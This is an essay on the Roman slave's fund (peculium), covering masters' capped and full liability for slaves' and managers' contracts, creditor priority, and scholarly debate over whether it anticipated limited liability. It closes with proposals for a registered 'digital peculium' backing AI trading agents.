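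Now suppose Stichus had spent 20 of B's loan on repairing his master's house. If Stichus had owed his master nothing, B could have claimed the 20 directly. But Stichus owes him 40, and Ulpian counted a slave's spending for his master as a gain to the master only to the extent that it exceeded the slave's debt to him. In Ulpian's example, a slave who owes his master 30 borrows 40 and spends it on the household, and the lender can claim 10. Under this rule, B has no separate claim for the repair. The 20 presumably reduces Stichus's debt to his master instead, so the judge deducts 20 rather than 40 and the fund is worth 80.

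| Situation | Value of the fund | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, A judged first | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| No repair, B judged first | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Repair costing 20, A judged first | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Repair costing 20, B judged first | 80 | 10 | 70 |

With A judged first, B receives 20 more than before, just as he would have with a separate claim, but only because the original fund could cover A's debt. If Stichus owed A 80, A would take the whole enlarged fund and B would get nothing, although B's money had paid for the repair. With a separate claim, A would have taken 60 and B would have kept his 20.

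The jurist Alfenus, writing in the first century BC, decided a real or imagined case involving both claims. A master leased land to his slave and supplied oxen, which proved unfit for the work. The master ordered the slave to sell them and buy replacements. The slave did so, but failed to pay for the new oxen and became insolvent. Alfenus replied that the fund consisted only of what was left after deducting the slave's debts to his master, but that the master, who had the new oxen, owed the seller the amount by which their value exceeded the price of the old ones. If the old pair had sold for 8 and the new pair was worth 11, the seller could have claimed 3 for the master's gain, even if the fund was empty.

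### Why a master would rather lend than give

The master could have put the 40 that Stichus owes him into the bakery as an addition to the fund instead of a loan. The fund would then be worth 100, and with A judged first, A and B would receive 50 each. By lending the money, the master keeps 40 that would otherwise have gone to B. Any master who expected to put more money into a slave's business therefore had a reason to lend it.

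The loan also changed which losses the master bore. The bakery owes A and B 120 between them. If the master had given the 40, he would bear any fall in the bakery's assets down to 120, and A and B would bear any further fall. With the loan, he bears the losses until the assets fall to 160. From there down to 40 he loses nothing more, because he still gets his 40 back. Below 40 he starts losing money again. The master knew the slave and could inspect the bakery, but between 160 and 40 he had no financial reason to do so.

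The deduction had some merit. A master who knew that he would be repaid before outsiders might lend to a struggling bakery when nobody else would, and the loan might save it. He also had less reason to seize the oven at the first sign of trouble, since the judge would deduct his loan whether or not he had collected it. If he had ranked equally with A and B, he would have had to race them to collect.

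The jurists required the debt to be real, just as they did when a master claimed to owe his slave money. This ruled out invented loans, but outsiders still had trouble discovering genuine ones. Aubert points out that creditors had to work out for themselves how far debts inside the household had reduced the fund. A moneylender who saw a busy bakery with 100 in assets could easily miss the debt of 40.

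Reputation may have restrained masters more than the law did. Dennis Kehoe, another contributor to du Plessis's collection, argues that owners with complex businesses had every incentive to honour their agents' contracts, whatever the law required, because refusing would have made future trade harder. This is plausible for a family that expected to borrow again next year, but less plausible for an owner who was leaving the trade, or whose slave had run up a debt far larger than the business the owner stood to lose. The owner whom Callistus wanted to sue preferred to rely on the cap.

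## Orders and appointed managers: liability without a cap

In their reply to Callistus, the emperor's officials agreed that owners were liable on their slaves' contracts only up to the value of the fund. But they had no doubt that a creditor could claim in full for whatever had gone to the owner's benefit, or for a contract with a manager in the business for which the owner had appointed him. *Callistus' Case. Some Legal Aspects of Roman Business Activities* (Zwalve, 2002) prints the reply, a single Latin sentence. The exception for managers was the more valuable of the two to creditors, because it covered the whole debt even if the owner had gained nothing.

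The praetor allowed three claims with no cap, under which a creditor could collect from anything the master owned. The actio quod iussu covered a transaction that the master had ordered, the actio institoria covered the contracts of a business manager, and the actio exercitoria covered those of a ship's captain. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) describes the capped claim as a fallback for cases with neither an order nor an appointment.

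### A master who ordered the deal

Ulpian held the master fully liable on an order because anyone who deals with a slave on the master's order is in a sense dealing with the master (Justinian's Digest 15.4.1). A flour merchant who delivers to Stichus on the master's instructions is relying on the master's credit and has no reason to care about the bakery's.

The order required little formality. According to Ulpian, a master could give it before witnesses, by letter, by word of mouth or through a messenger, and it could cover one contract or all of them. If he announced that people could do any business they liked with Stichus at the master's risk, Ulpian treated him as having ordered everything except what a special agreement excluded. Heine and Quintavalla describe the order as more formal than a manager's appointment, which is hard to reconcile with the methods Ulpian lists.

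Signing the slave's written contract also counted as an order, but guaranteeing the slave's debt did not. In Marcellus's view, a master who gave a guarantee was acting as any outsider might. If the guarantee proved worthless, the creditor could not argue that the master must at least have approved the deal.

A master was liable only for what he had authorised. If he told someone to lend Stichus money at six per cent, he owed the loan on those terms, but Stichus could not pledge the master's land for it without the master's consent. The master could withdraw the order as long as he told the creditor before the contract.

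Ulpian says in one passage that approving a transaction afterwards had the same effect as ordering it. In another, about things a slave had bought for his master, he says that later approval gives the seller only the claim for the master's gain. The difference would matter if Stichus had overpaid for something unnecessary, because the claim for gain was limited to the item's true value.

Creditors had to choose their claim carefully. Proculus held that a creditor who sued on the fund, when he could have sued on an order, permanently lost the better claim. Celsus would have helped a creditor who had been deceived.

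### A master who put someone in charge

A shopkeeper appointed a manager because he could not give a separate order for every jar of oil. This appointment, the praepositio, made the shopkeeper liable for the manager's contracts. Ulpian explains at Digest 14.3.1 that people who benefit from their managers' acts should also be liable for their managers' contracts.

The jurists applied the rule well beyond shops. They counted as managers people who ran a banker's table, supervised a building site, farmed land, drove mules or carried clothes from house to house for sale. Labeo discussed a baker who regularly sent a slave out to sell bread. The slave took payment in advance for daily deliveries, then stopped delivering. The baker was liable if he had allowed customers to pay in advance.

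A manager could be the principal's own slave, someone else's slave, or a free man or woman. Gaius remarks that many people put boys and girls in charge of shops, and Ulpian thought a principal who regretted appointing a child had only himself to blame. The principal was liable because he had chosen the manager, so he could be sued even if he owned neither the manager nor any fund.

Paul separates the two kinds of liability at Digest 14.3.17. If a shopkeeper appointed Titius's slave as his manager, a customer could sue the shopkeeper on the appointment or bring the other claims against Titius as the slave's owner. If the shopkeeper had forbidden people to deal with the slave, the customer could sue only Titius.

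The claim on an appointment had no one-year limit, and the appointment could outlast the person who made it. If a shopkeeper died and his heir was a small child, people who went on dealing with the manager could sue the child. Ulpian thought this fair because the guardians should have removed the manager if they did not want him.

### What the appointment covered

A manager bound the principal only in the business for which the principal had appointed him. Ulpian says the same of captains, whose appointment set the terms for anyone who contracted with them. The rulings, nearly all from titles 1 and 3 of Digest book 14, show how closely the jurists read these terms.

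| Appointed to | What the manager or captain did | Was the principal liable in full? |
|---|---|---|
| Sell goods | Bought goods | No |
| Buy goods | Borrowed money to buy them | Yes, unless forbidden to borrow |
| Buy and sell oil | Borrowed oil | Yes |
| Sell oil | Took a ring as a deposit and kept it | Yes, unless told to sell only for cash |
| Lend money at interest | Guaranteed someone else's debt | No |
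| Collect a household's income | Made other contracts | No |
| Carry vegetables or hemp by ship | Took a cargo of marble | No |
| Collect a ship's freight charges | Hired out the ship | No |

An appointment to do a job included the authority to do whatever the job normally required. Buying stock requires money, so a lender could assume that a manager appointed to buy it was allowed to borrow. Lending money does not require guaranteeing a stranger's debts, so an appointment to lend did not include the authority to give such guarantees.

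A principal could also enlarge an appointment by how he used the manager. Titianus Primus put a slave in charge of lending money against pledges. The slave also took on the debts of barley dealers, rented granaries and paid many people, and then ran away. When a creditor sued over the price of some barley, Titianus replied that he had never appointed the slave for that sort of business. The prefect of Rome's grain supply ruled against him. The jurist Paul, who recorded the appeal at Digest 14.5.8, saw no ground for the claim, but the emperor upheld the ruling because Titianus seemed to have made the slave his substitute in all these transactions.

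Zwalve thinks Titianus lost because he had let the slave's dealings go on for so long that he could no longer deny having authorised them. Modern lawyers would call this apparent authority. The explanation is sensible, but Paul's short report mentions only the range of the dealings and does not record that Titianus knew about them.

### The notice on the shop front

A principal who did not want people to deal with someone in his shop could put up a notice saying so. Ulpian gives the rules for these notices at Digest 14.3.11. The letters had to be plain enough to read from the ground, and the notice had to hang in a conspicuous place in front of the shop or wherever the business was done. It had to be in the language people read there, Greek or Latin. A proper notice applied even to a customer who said he hadn't seen it or couldn't read.

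The customer could also sue in full if the principal posted the notice after the contract, if something hid it, if a passer-by took it down, or if age or rain made it illegible. The principal bore the loss even when the manager himself removed the notice to cheat a customer, unless the customer was in on the fraud.

Ulpian also let principals set narrower limits. They could require a pledge for every sale on credit, or the involvement of a particular person. They could appoint several managers who had to act together, or exclude one customer or a whole class of merchants. But a principal who kept changing whom he excluded was liable to all of them, because people who make contracts ought not to be deceived. If he banned all dealings, the person in the shop was only a caretaker and could not sell even the cheapest thing in it.

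It is less clear whether a limit bound a customer who could not have known about it. Ulpian says that a lender could not sue for the full debt if the principal had forbidden the manager to borrow, and he does not ask whether the lender knew. Yet if private instructions were always enough to bind customers, it would hardly have mattered that rain had washed out the notice. Perhaps customers had to find out for themselves what kind of business the manager ran, but the principal had to publicize a ban on anything that business normally involved. This would fit most of the rulings, though Ulpian does not state it as a rule.

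Paul's ruling on the slave Januarius showed that a notice did not remove the capped claim. Proculus reached a similar result for a master who had personally warned someone not to lend to his slave. The warning gave the master a defence to the claim for the whole debt. But if the slave had a fund, or the money had gone into the master's business, a master who refused to pay even that amount was acting in bad faith, and the lender could say so in reply.

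### Captains

The actio exercitoria applied to the person who ran a ship as a business and took its income, whether he owned the ship or leased it. He was liable in full for the contracts of the captain he had appointed. He was not liable for contracts made by an ordinary sailor, but he was liable for wrongs that the crew committed.

Ulpian's reason was that people dealing with a captain often had no time or opportunity to find out who he was. A customer could ask about a shop manager first, but a merchant with cargo on the quay might have to use whichever ship was leaving.

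This led Ulpian, following Julian, to protect people who dealt with a captain's deputy. The deputy could bind the ship's operator even if the operator didn't know he had been appointed. Ulpian extended this to cases where the operator had expressly told the captain not to appoint that man. In those cases, the outsider's need for protection outweighed the principal's instructions. Other limits still counted, as the marble case shows. If an operator appointed two captains on condition that neither act without the other, anyone who contracted with only one of them did so at their own risk.

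Sometimes a slave was the operator, using assets from his fund to run the ship and appointing its captain. If his master had consented, the master was liable in full. If the master had not known, he was liable only up to the value of the fund. Ulpian was unsure about a master who had known and said nothing, but decided against full liability. If a slave used the fund for another trade, such as cloth, the master's liability was capped even if he had consented. Ulpian explained the difference by the great public importance of shipping.

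Pelloso suggests that uncapped claims suited local trade, where the parties were close, while trade over a wider area needed the master's liability to be limited. The rule for captains does not fit this well, since Ulpian defended full liability by arguing that merchants could not make inquiries.

### Callistus and the surplus

No figures survive from Callistus's case, but suppose the debt was 100 gold coins and the fund was worth 60. The owner would pay 60, and Callistus wanted the other 40. If the slave had spent 15 of the money on the owner's house, Callistus could recover 75. If the slave had made the contract as the owner's manager, within the scope of his appointment, Callistus could recover all 100. The reply gives no details of the slave's work, so it is impossible to tell whether Callistus could have made either claim.

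Zwalve reads the case as showing how close the fund came to a modern company. He argues that a master who granted a fund had in practice separated it from the rest of his estate, and was in much the same position as a shareholder. Full liability normally required an express order. Shop managers and captains were exceptions, because the master had presented them to the public as acting for him. Zwalve considers a manager's shop part of the master's own estate, not part of the fund.

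This explains the structure of the emperor's reply, but Zwalve goes further. He says of the runaway moneylender that Titianus would not have been liable in full if he had given the slave a fund. The Digest gives little support for that. The jurists evidently thought that granting a fund did not cancel an appointment and that a creditor could have both claims against the same master, since the notice about Januarius ended only one of them.

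### A loan to a slave with two businesses

Suppose Stichus runs the bakery from his own fund and also manages his master's oil shop. The fund is worth 10, and he owes his master nothing. He borrows 50 from a moneylender without saying which business it is for.

The jurists' rulings on similar loans suggest that silence would hurt the moneylender. Africanus, at Digest 14.1.7, discusses a captain who borrowed money to repair his ship. The lender had to show that the ship needed repairs at the time, and he could not claim the whole sum if he had lent much more than they would cost. He also had to use some common sense, for example by not lending money for a sail on an island where nobody sold sails. But he did not have to prove that the captain had spent the money on the ship, because that would have made him do the owner's job. Africanus applies almost the same rule to shop managers.

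Ofilius had drawn a related distinction. If a captain borrowed money for repairs and later decided to keep it, the ship's operator had to repay the lender. The operator did not have to repay if the captain had meant to cheat the lender from the start and had never said that the money was for the ship.

The moneylender had more help if Stichus had a general power to borrow. At Arles, a master put a slave in charge of an oil business and also authorised him to take loans. A lender sued on the assumption that his loan was for the oil business, but could not prove that it was. Suing had used up his claim, but Julian allowed him another, modelled on the first, because the master had appointed the slave to borrow as well as to run the oil business.

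| What happened | Moneylender probably recovers |
|---|---|
| The shop needed 50 worth of oil, the moneylender lent for that purpose, and Stichus kept the money | 50 |
| The moneylender never asked, and Stichus spent the money on himself | 10 |
| The moneylender never asked, and Stichus spent 20 on oil for the shop and the rest on himself | 30 |
| The master had also given Stichus a general power to borrow | 50 |
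| A clear notice at the shop forbade loans to Stichus, who spent the money on himself | 10 |

The fund is worth 10 in every row. The master's liability varies with what he had authorised and with the moneylender's reasons for thinking the loan was for the shop. The appointment also shifts the risk of dishonesty to the master. If Stichus pocketed a loan that the shop had needed, the master who had chosen him bore the loss, whereas a lender whose claim depended on the master's gain bore it himself.

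In the carton example, if the food company had put its purchasing agent in charge of buying packaging, the Roman rule for managers would make it liable for the full $60,000, not just the $10,000 in the wallet. If it had appointed the agent only to buy labels and tape, and had made this as plain to printers as a notice on a shop front, the printer could not base a claim on the appointment.

Heine and Quintavalla similarly suggest that an AI system's owner should answer for the tasks the system is supposed to perform in the owner's business, and that liability for anything else could at most pass to the producer or programmer. This is more generous to the owner than the Roman scheme, in which a master whose slave had gone beyond his appointment could still be liable up to the value of the slave's fund. Under that scheme, the printer would have a claim for up to $10,000.

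## Who was paid first, and whether this was limited liability

Suppose Stichus opened his bakery with money from his fund, and his master knows about it and says nothing, but has not ordered any deal or appointed him to run the shop. The claims for the whole debt do not apply. Under the ordinary capped claim, the master would still collect the 40 gold coins Stichus owes him before the flour merchant, A, or the moneylender, B, got anything. The praetor did not think a master who knew about the business deserved to come first, so the actio tributoria (Digest 14.4) made him share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to their debts.

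### Knowing about the trade

Ulpian explains at Digest 14.4.1 that a master lost his priority if he knew of the trade and did not protest, even if he did not actively want it. A master could therefore keep his priority by objecting to the trade or by not finding out about it.

The jurists had to decide whose knowledge counted. If two people owned Stichus and only one knew about the bakery, creditors could bring the new claim against that one, but whatever Stichus owed the other owner was still deducted first and in full. Pomponius held a master to what his representative knew. When the master was a child and his guardian knew, Ulpian made the child liable only for what he had gained. If a sub-slave ran the business and only the slave above him knew, the sub-slave's creditors had to use the capped claim. The master could then deduct what the sub-slave owed him, but not what the sub-slave owed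 the slave above.

The food company in the carton example could hardly deny knowing that its purchasing agent made purchases. So even if the company escaped the claim on an appointment, the Roman rules, copied faithfully, would rarely let a principal like this one collect its own loans first.

It was also somewhat unclear which trades the edict covered, because its wording referred to merchandise. Ulpian notes that the word, read narrowly, excludes fullers (who cleaned cloth), tailors and weavers, but he reports Pedius's view that the edict extended to every kind of business. Mazzoleni (2016), in *D.14.4.1.1 e il concetto di merx peculiaris*, compares this passage with others in the Digest and concludes that the jurists gradually widened the edict, possibly to all commercial activity. A baker sells goods, so the edict probably covered Stichus's creditors on either reading.

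### What the creditors shared

The pool was the part of the fund that the slave used in his trade. Ulpian included the goods, the money from sales, what customers still owed, and any slaves bought with the profits. Labeo added the tools, since they were usually bought with money from the business. Silver or gold that Stichus owned stayed outside the pool unless he had bought it with money from the trade.

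The master's deduction reduced the fund but not the pool, so the pool could be worth something when the fund was worth nothing. If Stichus held goods worth 80 and owed his master 100, a supplier to whom he owed 60 would get nothing from the capped claim. If all the goods were trading stock and there were no other creditors, the supplier would get 30 from the pool, because the 80 would be shared proportionally among debts of 160.

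If a slave ran two trades, each trade had its own pool for paying creditors. Ulpian gives the example of a slave who made cloaks and also wove linen. Ulpian kept the two groups of creditors separate because each had given credit to the business more than to the slave. He also separated the creditors of two shops in the same trade, one in a part of Rome called the Bucinum and the other across the Tiber. Otherwise, he wrote, one shop's creditors might recover their money at the expense of the other's.

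All the claimants on one shop shared in all its goods, even those that one creditor's money had paid for. A creditor could do better by taking a pledge of the stock, which put him ahead of the master. A supplier might do better still. If A had delivered flour and received neither payment nor security, he still owned the flour and could reclaim any sacks Stichus hadn't used.

### A master who divided the stock himself

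The master normally carried out the division. He could claim a share for anything the slave owed him, even if it was unrelated to the bakery, because Labeo thought it enough that the master had lost the right to be paid first. A creditor who turned up alone received his full proportion, but had to promise to refund part of it if others appeared later. He made the master a similar promise in case the slave turned out to owe the master more. Pedius allowed a master who did not want the trouble of dividing the goods to surrender them, and Ulpian thought the praetor should then appoint an arbiter to distribute them. Historians still disagree about whether creditors needed an order from the praetor to start the process or could simply ask.

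The lawsuit came after the distribution, and Cassarino (2016) describes it as available only where the master or father had distributed fraudulently. Ulpian's examples include a master who kept too much, but also one who deliberately sold stock too cheaply, let it go to ruin or failed to collect from buyers. A master who underpaid because he did not know how much his slave had put into the trade was not acting in bad faith, but he was acting in bad faith if he learned the facts and still did not pay. Labeo also allowed the claim against a master who denied that there was any debt, since otherwise every master would have had a reason to deny it.

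Julian worked through the figures at Digest 14.4.12. The stock was worth 30 gold coins. The master had lent 15 of his own money, and two other creditors had lent 30 between them. The master took 15 and left 15 for the others, when he should have taken 10 and given them 10 each. He therefore had to hand over another 5 to them. The slave still owed him that 5, so he could deduct it if someone sued on the rest of the fund.

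As Ulpian describes it, the claim made the master pay the difference between what he had distributed and what he should have. A master who was caught therefore ended up about as well off as if he had distributed honestly, which seems a weak deterrent when he was both distributor and competing creditor. But Julian put no time limit on the claim, even after the slave had died, and it could be brought against the master's heir for whatever had reached the heir.

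### The bakery under each claim

Stichus's bakery has assets of 100, and he owes 40 to his master, 50 to A and 70 to B. If the whole fund is trading stock, 100 has to cover debts of 160, so everyone receives 62.5 per cent of what they are owed. The master gets 25, A gets 31.25 and B gets 43.75.

| Creditors' claim | A receives | B receives | Effect on the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at the fund, A judged first | 50 | 10 | Keeps 40 |
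| Capped at the fund, B judged first | 0 | 60 | Keeps 40 |
| Trading stock shared | 31.25 | 43.75 | Keeps 25 |
| Full liability for an appointed manager | 50 | 70 | Loses the 100 and pays 20 more |

Sharing gives the outsiders 75 instead of 60, and the extra 15 comes from the master. It also gives him less reason to lend to the bakery rather than add to the fund. If he had given Stichus the money, A and B would have divided the entire 100, so lending saves him 25 under sharing, compared with 40 under the capped claim.

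A and B each do better under the capped claim if they get judgment first, and much worse if they don't. So the creditor who expects to get judgment second has the most reason to want the stock shared. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci point out that equal treatment also removed a reason to force an early sale. Under the capped claim, A might make Stichus sell the oven, fearing that B would get to court first, even if the bakery could have recovered. But the Digest's title on the actio tributoria doesn't clearly settle what happened if A won a capped claim against the same stock while B was asking for a share of it.

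A creditor had to choose one claim or the other for each debt. Gaius gives two reasons for sometimes preferring the capped one. The slave might owe his master nothing, so that the master had nothing to deduct, or the trade might use only a half or a third of the fund. With Stichus's debts, A and B would together receive three quarters of the trading stock if they shared it with the master, or 60 under the capped claim. Sharing would therefore give them more only if the stock made up more than 80 of the fund's 100. To choose well, A would have needed to know how much of the fund was in the trade and how much Stichus owed everybody, and he had no control over either.

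### A partition with two sides

A legal partition can protect the owner from the business's creditors (owner shielding) or the business from the owner's creditors (entity shielding). In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), Hansmann and Kraakman called the first defensive asset partitioning and the second affirmative asset partitioning. They thought defensive partitioning, which includes limited liability, was "of distinctly secondary importance". *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006), which they wrote with Squire, introduced the term entity shielding and again ranked it above owner shielding.

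Each kind of shielding has degrees. Weak entity shielding only settles who is paid first. In a traditional partnership, the firm's creditors have first claim on the firm's assets, but a partner's own creditors can still force the firm to liquidate to reach that partner's share. Under strong entity shielding, which a modern company has, a shareholder's creditors can take the shares but cannot force the company to liquidate.

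Hansmann and colleagues think entity shielding is valuable mainly because it saves creditors work. A supplier with first claim on a firm's assets can concentrate on that firm's accounts and worry less about the owners' private debts. Bankruptcy is also faster, because a court can pay the firm's creditors without waiting to hear from all the owners' personal creditors.

#### Protecting the master

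Hansmann and colleagues classify the ordinary cap on the master's liability, with its exception for his gains, as strong owner shielding, the same category as a modern shareholder's limited liability.

According to Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, one critic, Massimo Montanari, denies that the liability was limited at all, because of the exception for gains. This seems too strict, since a master who had received nothing from the borrowed money could still lose no more than the fund. The exception did give masters less protection than modern shareholders, who can usually keep dividends that the company paid lawfully.

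Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti (2009), in *Early elements of the corporate form*, observe that limited liability in Roman law began as a concession to creditors. Creditors had no claim at all until the praetor gave them a capped one, so a Roman grain dealer had reason to welcome it. But if the carton order binds the food company, the printer already has a claim to the whole debt and would want something in return for accepting a cap.

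#### Protecting the fund

Entity shielding makes the comparison with a company difficult. Suppose the master is bankrupt. He has the bakery, worth 100, and another 100 in other property. He owes his personal lenders 180, and his slave owes A and B 120. If the law pooled all the assets and debts, 200 of assets would cover two thirds of 300 in debts, and A and B would get 80 between them. If it capped their claim at the fund's 60 but let the lenders share in the bakery in proportion to their claims, A and B would get 50. They would get the full 60 only if the law both capped their claim and reserved that much of the bakery for them.

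Hansmann and colleagues think the Romans probably had the version that pays 50. They call it "a sort of anti-entity" because it leaves the business's creditors worse off than no partition would, and they know of no modern business form like it. However, they put a question mark after the peculium in their table of legal forms.

Their main evidence is the special fund for a son's military earnings. They reason that nobody would have needed to give its creditors priority expressly if the creditors of every fund already had it. The argument is reasonable but not strong, because a son on active service could dispose of his military fund and leave it by will, so its creditors may have had priority because the money was very nearly his. Two Italian scholars, Siro Solazzi and Andrea Di Porto, supposed that creditors of ordinary funds had priority too, but according to Hansmann and colleagues they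 did so mostly because it seemed logical.

Hansmann and colleagues reply that the opposite rule made sense. Without it, a master close to ruin could have moved his property into a protected fund and urged his slave to borrow against it for a risky venture. The master would have kept any profit, while his personal lenders would have borne much of the loss. Rich Romans also borrowed heavily to run for office, and they could borrow more if their lenders had a claim on everything they owned. A slave's creditors had only one owner to investigate. These are good reasons for the rule, but they don't show that Rome had it.

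The fund's creditors did have some protection in practice. Limited liability stopped the creditors of one slave's fund from reaching another slave's, and Ulpian's separate pools for the cloak business and the linen business divided the creditors further. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci describe this as "a small measure of entity shielding", which is more cautious than the 2009 paper's statement that slave-run business had all the distinctive features of modern corporations. These rules protected creditors only against other people who had dealt with slaves. Ulpian calls the master and the trade's creditors to share the stock, and he does not mention the master's own lenders. However, he was discussing a master who had cheated in the distribution, and a bankrupt master would have raised a different problem.

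### Did Romans use it as a company?

The modern argument began with Di Porto's 1984 book. In his account, several Romans could buy a slave together, put capital into the slave's fund and leave him to run a business, with sub-slaves under him if it grew. The owners would risk no more than the fund and would not have to manage anything. As he describes it, the arrangement sounds like a company with shareholders and a managing director.

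His evidence consists of rulings on jointly owned slaves. A creditor could sue any one of the owners for the whole amount the claim allowed, and that owner then recovered the others' shares from them. Gaius explained that someone who had dealt with one person should not have to divide his lawsuit among several defendants. The rulings show that the law could handle joint businesses, but brothers who had inherited a slave from their father would need exactly the same rules, and we cannot tell from most of the rulings how the owners came to share the slave.

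Di Porto found supporters, but Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci also list many critics. Alfons Bürge objected that jointly owned slaves were often workers rather than managers, and that any owner could break up the business by suing to divide the common property. Theo Mayer-Maly doubted that anyone could tell how widespread the practice was. Jean Andreau, a historian of Roman banking, thought that comparisons with modern firms ignored large differences in law, technology and economic thought.

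Andreas Fleckner, a legal historian at a Max Planck Institute, goes further and argues that no surviving source supports the idea that Romans used the fund to organize larger ventures, and that its rules were in some respects ill-suited to financing them. He asks whether it was mainly a way of making gifts to sons and slaves. Legal History Blog reproduces this abstract in *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013) and a second one, in which he explains the poor fit, in *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014). An ordinary Roman partnership was fragile because partners could withdraw their money at any time and many events could dissolve the partnership. A jointly owned slave's fund could end for the same reasons, and also if the slave died.

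A slave-run business legally ended when the slave died, which is a serious objection to the claim that such businesses had the continuity of a company. The praetor let creditors sue for a year after the death, but that did not keep the business going. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci have a better case when an owner sold the slave and the fund together, since the business could then carry on under the buyer. But a company needs to survive a death as well as a sale, and investors in a shipyard would not have wanted their capital to depend on one man's health.

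Fleckner's suggestion about gifts is harder to accept as a full explanation. A father who wanted to give his son an allowance would not have needed the elaborate rules on deductions and trading stock in Digest books 14 and 15. Those rules make sense only if people regularly sold and lent to slaves who had funds, or at least if the jurists thought they did. Fleckner accepts that a master could take part in a slave's business at lower risk by granting a fund. He disputes the idea that investors combined their capital this way, but that objection does not apply to a single master who owned a bakery.

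Mazzoleni argues that separating the fund from the master's other property was enough to limit the master's liability in court, but that a business could not be even an embryonic legal person unless the slave who ran it could also dispose of its assets. On that view, the slave's power to pay a supplier matters as much as the cap on the master's liability, a point missing from accounts that look only at the lawsuits.

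### Why the businesses stayed small

Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci accept that slave-run businesses were mostly small, but they deny that this makes them unimportant. They attribute the small size to conflicts among creditors and to the cost of supervision. If each joint owner has to supervise every other, at a cost of *m* per person supervised, *n* owners spend *n*(*n* − 1)*m* in total. Two owners spend 2*m*, while ten spend 90*m*. At some point, another owner would add more in supervision costs than they bring in money.

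They present this as a simplified picture, not an estimate, and its main assumption is open to question. Shareholders in a modern company don't watch each other, partly because a shareholder cannot withdraw the firm's assets or bind the others. The cost in the formula is high because the Roman rules let joint owners harm one another. For instance, a creditor could collect everything from the one solvent owner and leave him to pursue the rest. So the formula describes a consequence of the missing protections more than a separate cause. Poor accounts made the problem worse, since Roman bookkeeping mostly recorded debts and credits in order of date and no independent body checked the records.

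Fleckner thinks that social and political reservations, more than economics or legal doctrine, kept Roman businesses small and unstable. Hansmann and colleagues lean the same way. They do not believe the Romans lacked the ideas, because Rome already had something much closer to a company in the societas publicanorum, a kind of firm that bid for state contracts such as public works and tax collection. It seems to have had passive investors with limited liability, tradable shares, and an existence that did not end when a member died. It declined under the emperors, who were jealous of its wealth and took over much of its work, while the jurists were still refining the rules on slaves.

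Novkirishka-Stoyanova (2020), in *Le pécule romain et l'origine de la responsabilite limitée en droit romain*, treats the peculium as the origin of limited liability in Roman law. *Limitation of liability*, a Spanish-language study of the idea's Roman foundations, also finds a first appearance there, but says present knowledge is probably not enough to trace a line of development from Rome to modern limited liability.

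### What the texts cannot count

Nearly all the evidence for the fund's commercial use comes from jurists, who wrote about difficult cases. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci deliberately confine their analysis to features the jurists discuss. That suits a study of how the rules worked, but it cannot show how many bakeries were run this way. A ruling on two shops in Rome might reflect many disputes, a single one, or a hypothetical case invented for teaching. The few literary references, including those in Plautus's comedies and Virgil's first *Eclogue*, suggest that slaves' funds were generally modest, but they are not a survey of businesses.

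Fleckner's evidence is broader. Delaware Litigation's *Corporate law lessons from ancient Rome* (2011) quotes him as saying he considered all the surviving legal and literary sources in Latin and Greek. But his argument depends on what those sources don't mention, and most of what Romans wrote down about their businesses has been lost. The lack of a mention proves very little about small firms, because no historian would have recorded how a slave financed a purchase such as an oven.

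The lack of evidence is a stronger argument against large businesses run through a slave's fund than against small ones. The companies that worked for the state appear in private letters and other non-legal writing, and even for them the highest number of full members on record is 19, possibly spread over three firms. If groups of wealthy Romans had regularly pooled large sums in a slave's fund, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

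## Proposals for a digital peculium

A Roman creditor usually had to guess how much a slave's fund held and who else had a claim on it. In 2008, Andrew Katz proposed a registered fund to back trading software, which was meant to remove that guesswork. Later writers call such a fund a digital peculium, and they disagree about how much it should protect the principal.

### A register for trading software

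Katz began with how financial markets already handled trading programs. Members of an exchange sign a framework agreement that settles who is liable when a trade goes wrong, and their software trades under it. Katz called this a walled garden because it works only among members. He thought this was a serious drawback, since the number of possible trades grows roughly with the square of the number of traders. Ten traders can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. He wanted terms on which an agent could deal with strangers.

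His article for SCL proposes a voluntary scheme. An owner registers the agent and gets a digital certificate that proves its identity, much as a website's certificate proves that the site is genuine. The register lists the agent's owner, the size of its fund and the claims the fund might still have to pay. An insurer or another financial institution backs the fund. In return, the owner's liability on the agent's contracts is limited to the value of the fund. An owner who doesn't register the agent remains liable for everything it does, or under whatever rule would otherwise apply.

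Katz expected the institution to demand a deposit of the full amount at first. Once it understood the risks of a particular agent, it could let the owner replace part of the deposit with cover for an annual fee. He saw this as a way to combine Giovanni Sartor's earlier proposal for a deposit with Curtis Karnow's for an insurance scheme. He also thought his own scheme would be much simpler than a company, since each agent would have one owner and would need no separate accounts or rules about shareholders.

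The cap would not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone. Katz calls these the obvious exceptions and does not offer a complete list. He describes the Roman claim that let creditors recover what the master had gained, but does not include it in his scheme. If the food company's agent ordered the $60,000 worth of cartons and the company used them all, it could apparently pay only $10,000.

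In a later slide presentation, Katz (2019) restated the digital peculium as a set of liability rules for commercial transactions, which still included an authenticated identity and an insurance scheme. He and Michaela MacDonald then developed it in a 2020 book chapter. Özbay's Turkish survey of these proposals, *Dijital Peculium Kavramı* (2021), reports that the chapter kept the certificate voluntary and had the register updated after every transaction.

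### One sale on the register

Pending claims are the hardest part of the register to maintain. Katz proposes that the parties to each deal agree on the most that either could later claim and record that amount on the register. A new counterparty could then rely on any part of the fund not already set aside for earlier deals.

Suppose the food company registers its purchasing agent with a fund of $10,000. The agent has already ordered tape in a deal with a maximum exposure of $3,000. It is now negotiating to buy cartons from the printer for $4,000, payable in thirty days. The printer also wants cover for a reprint in case the company's artwork is wrong, so they agree on a maximum exposure of $5,000.

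| Event | Fund | Pending exposures | Free balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carton sale | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| The printer accepts the order | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| The agent pays the $4,000 price | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Both sides confirm they are satisfied | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

While the carton sale is open, a label maker who wants $2,500 of cover would have to refuse the agent's order or ask for payment in advance. Once the sale closes, the label maker can accept the order.

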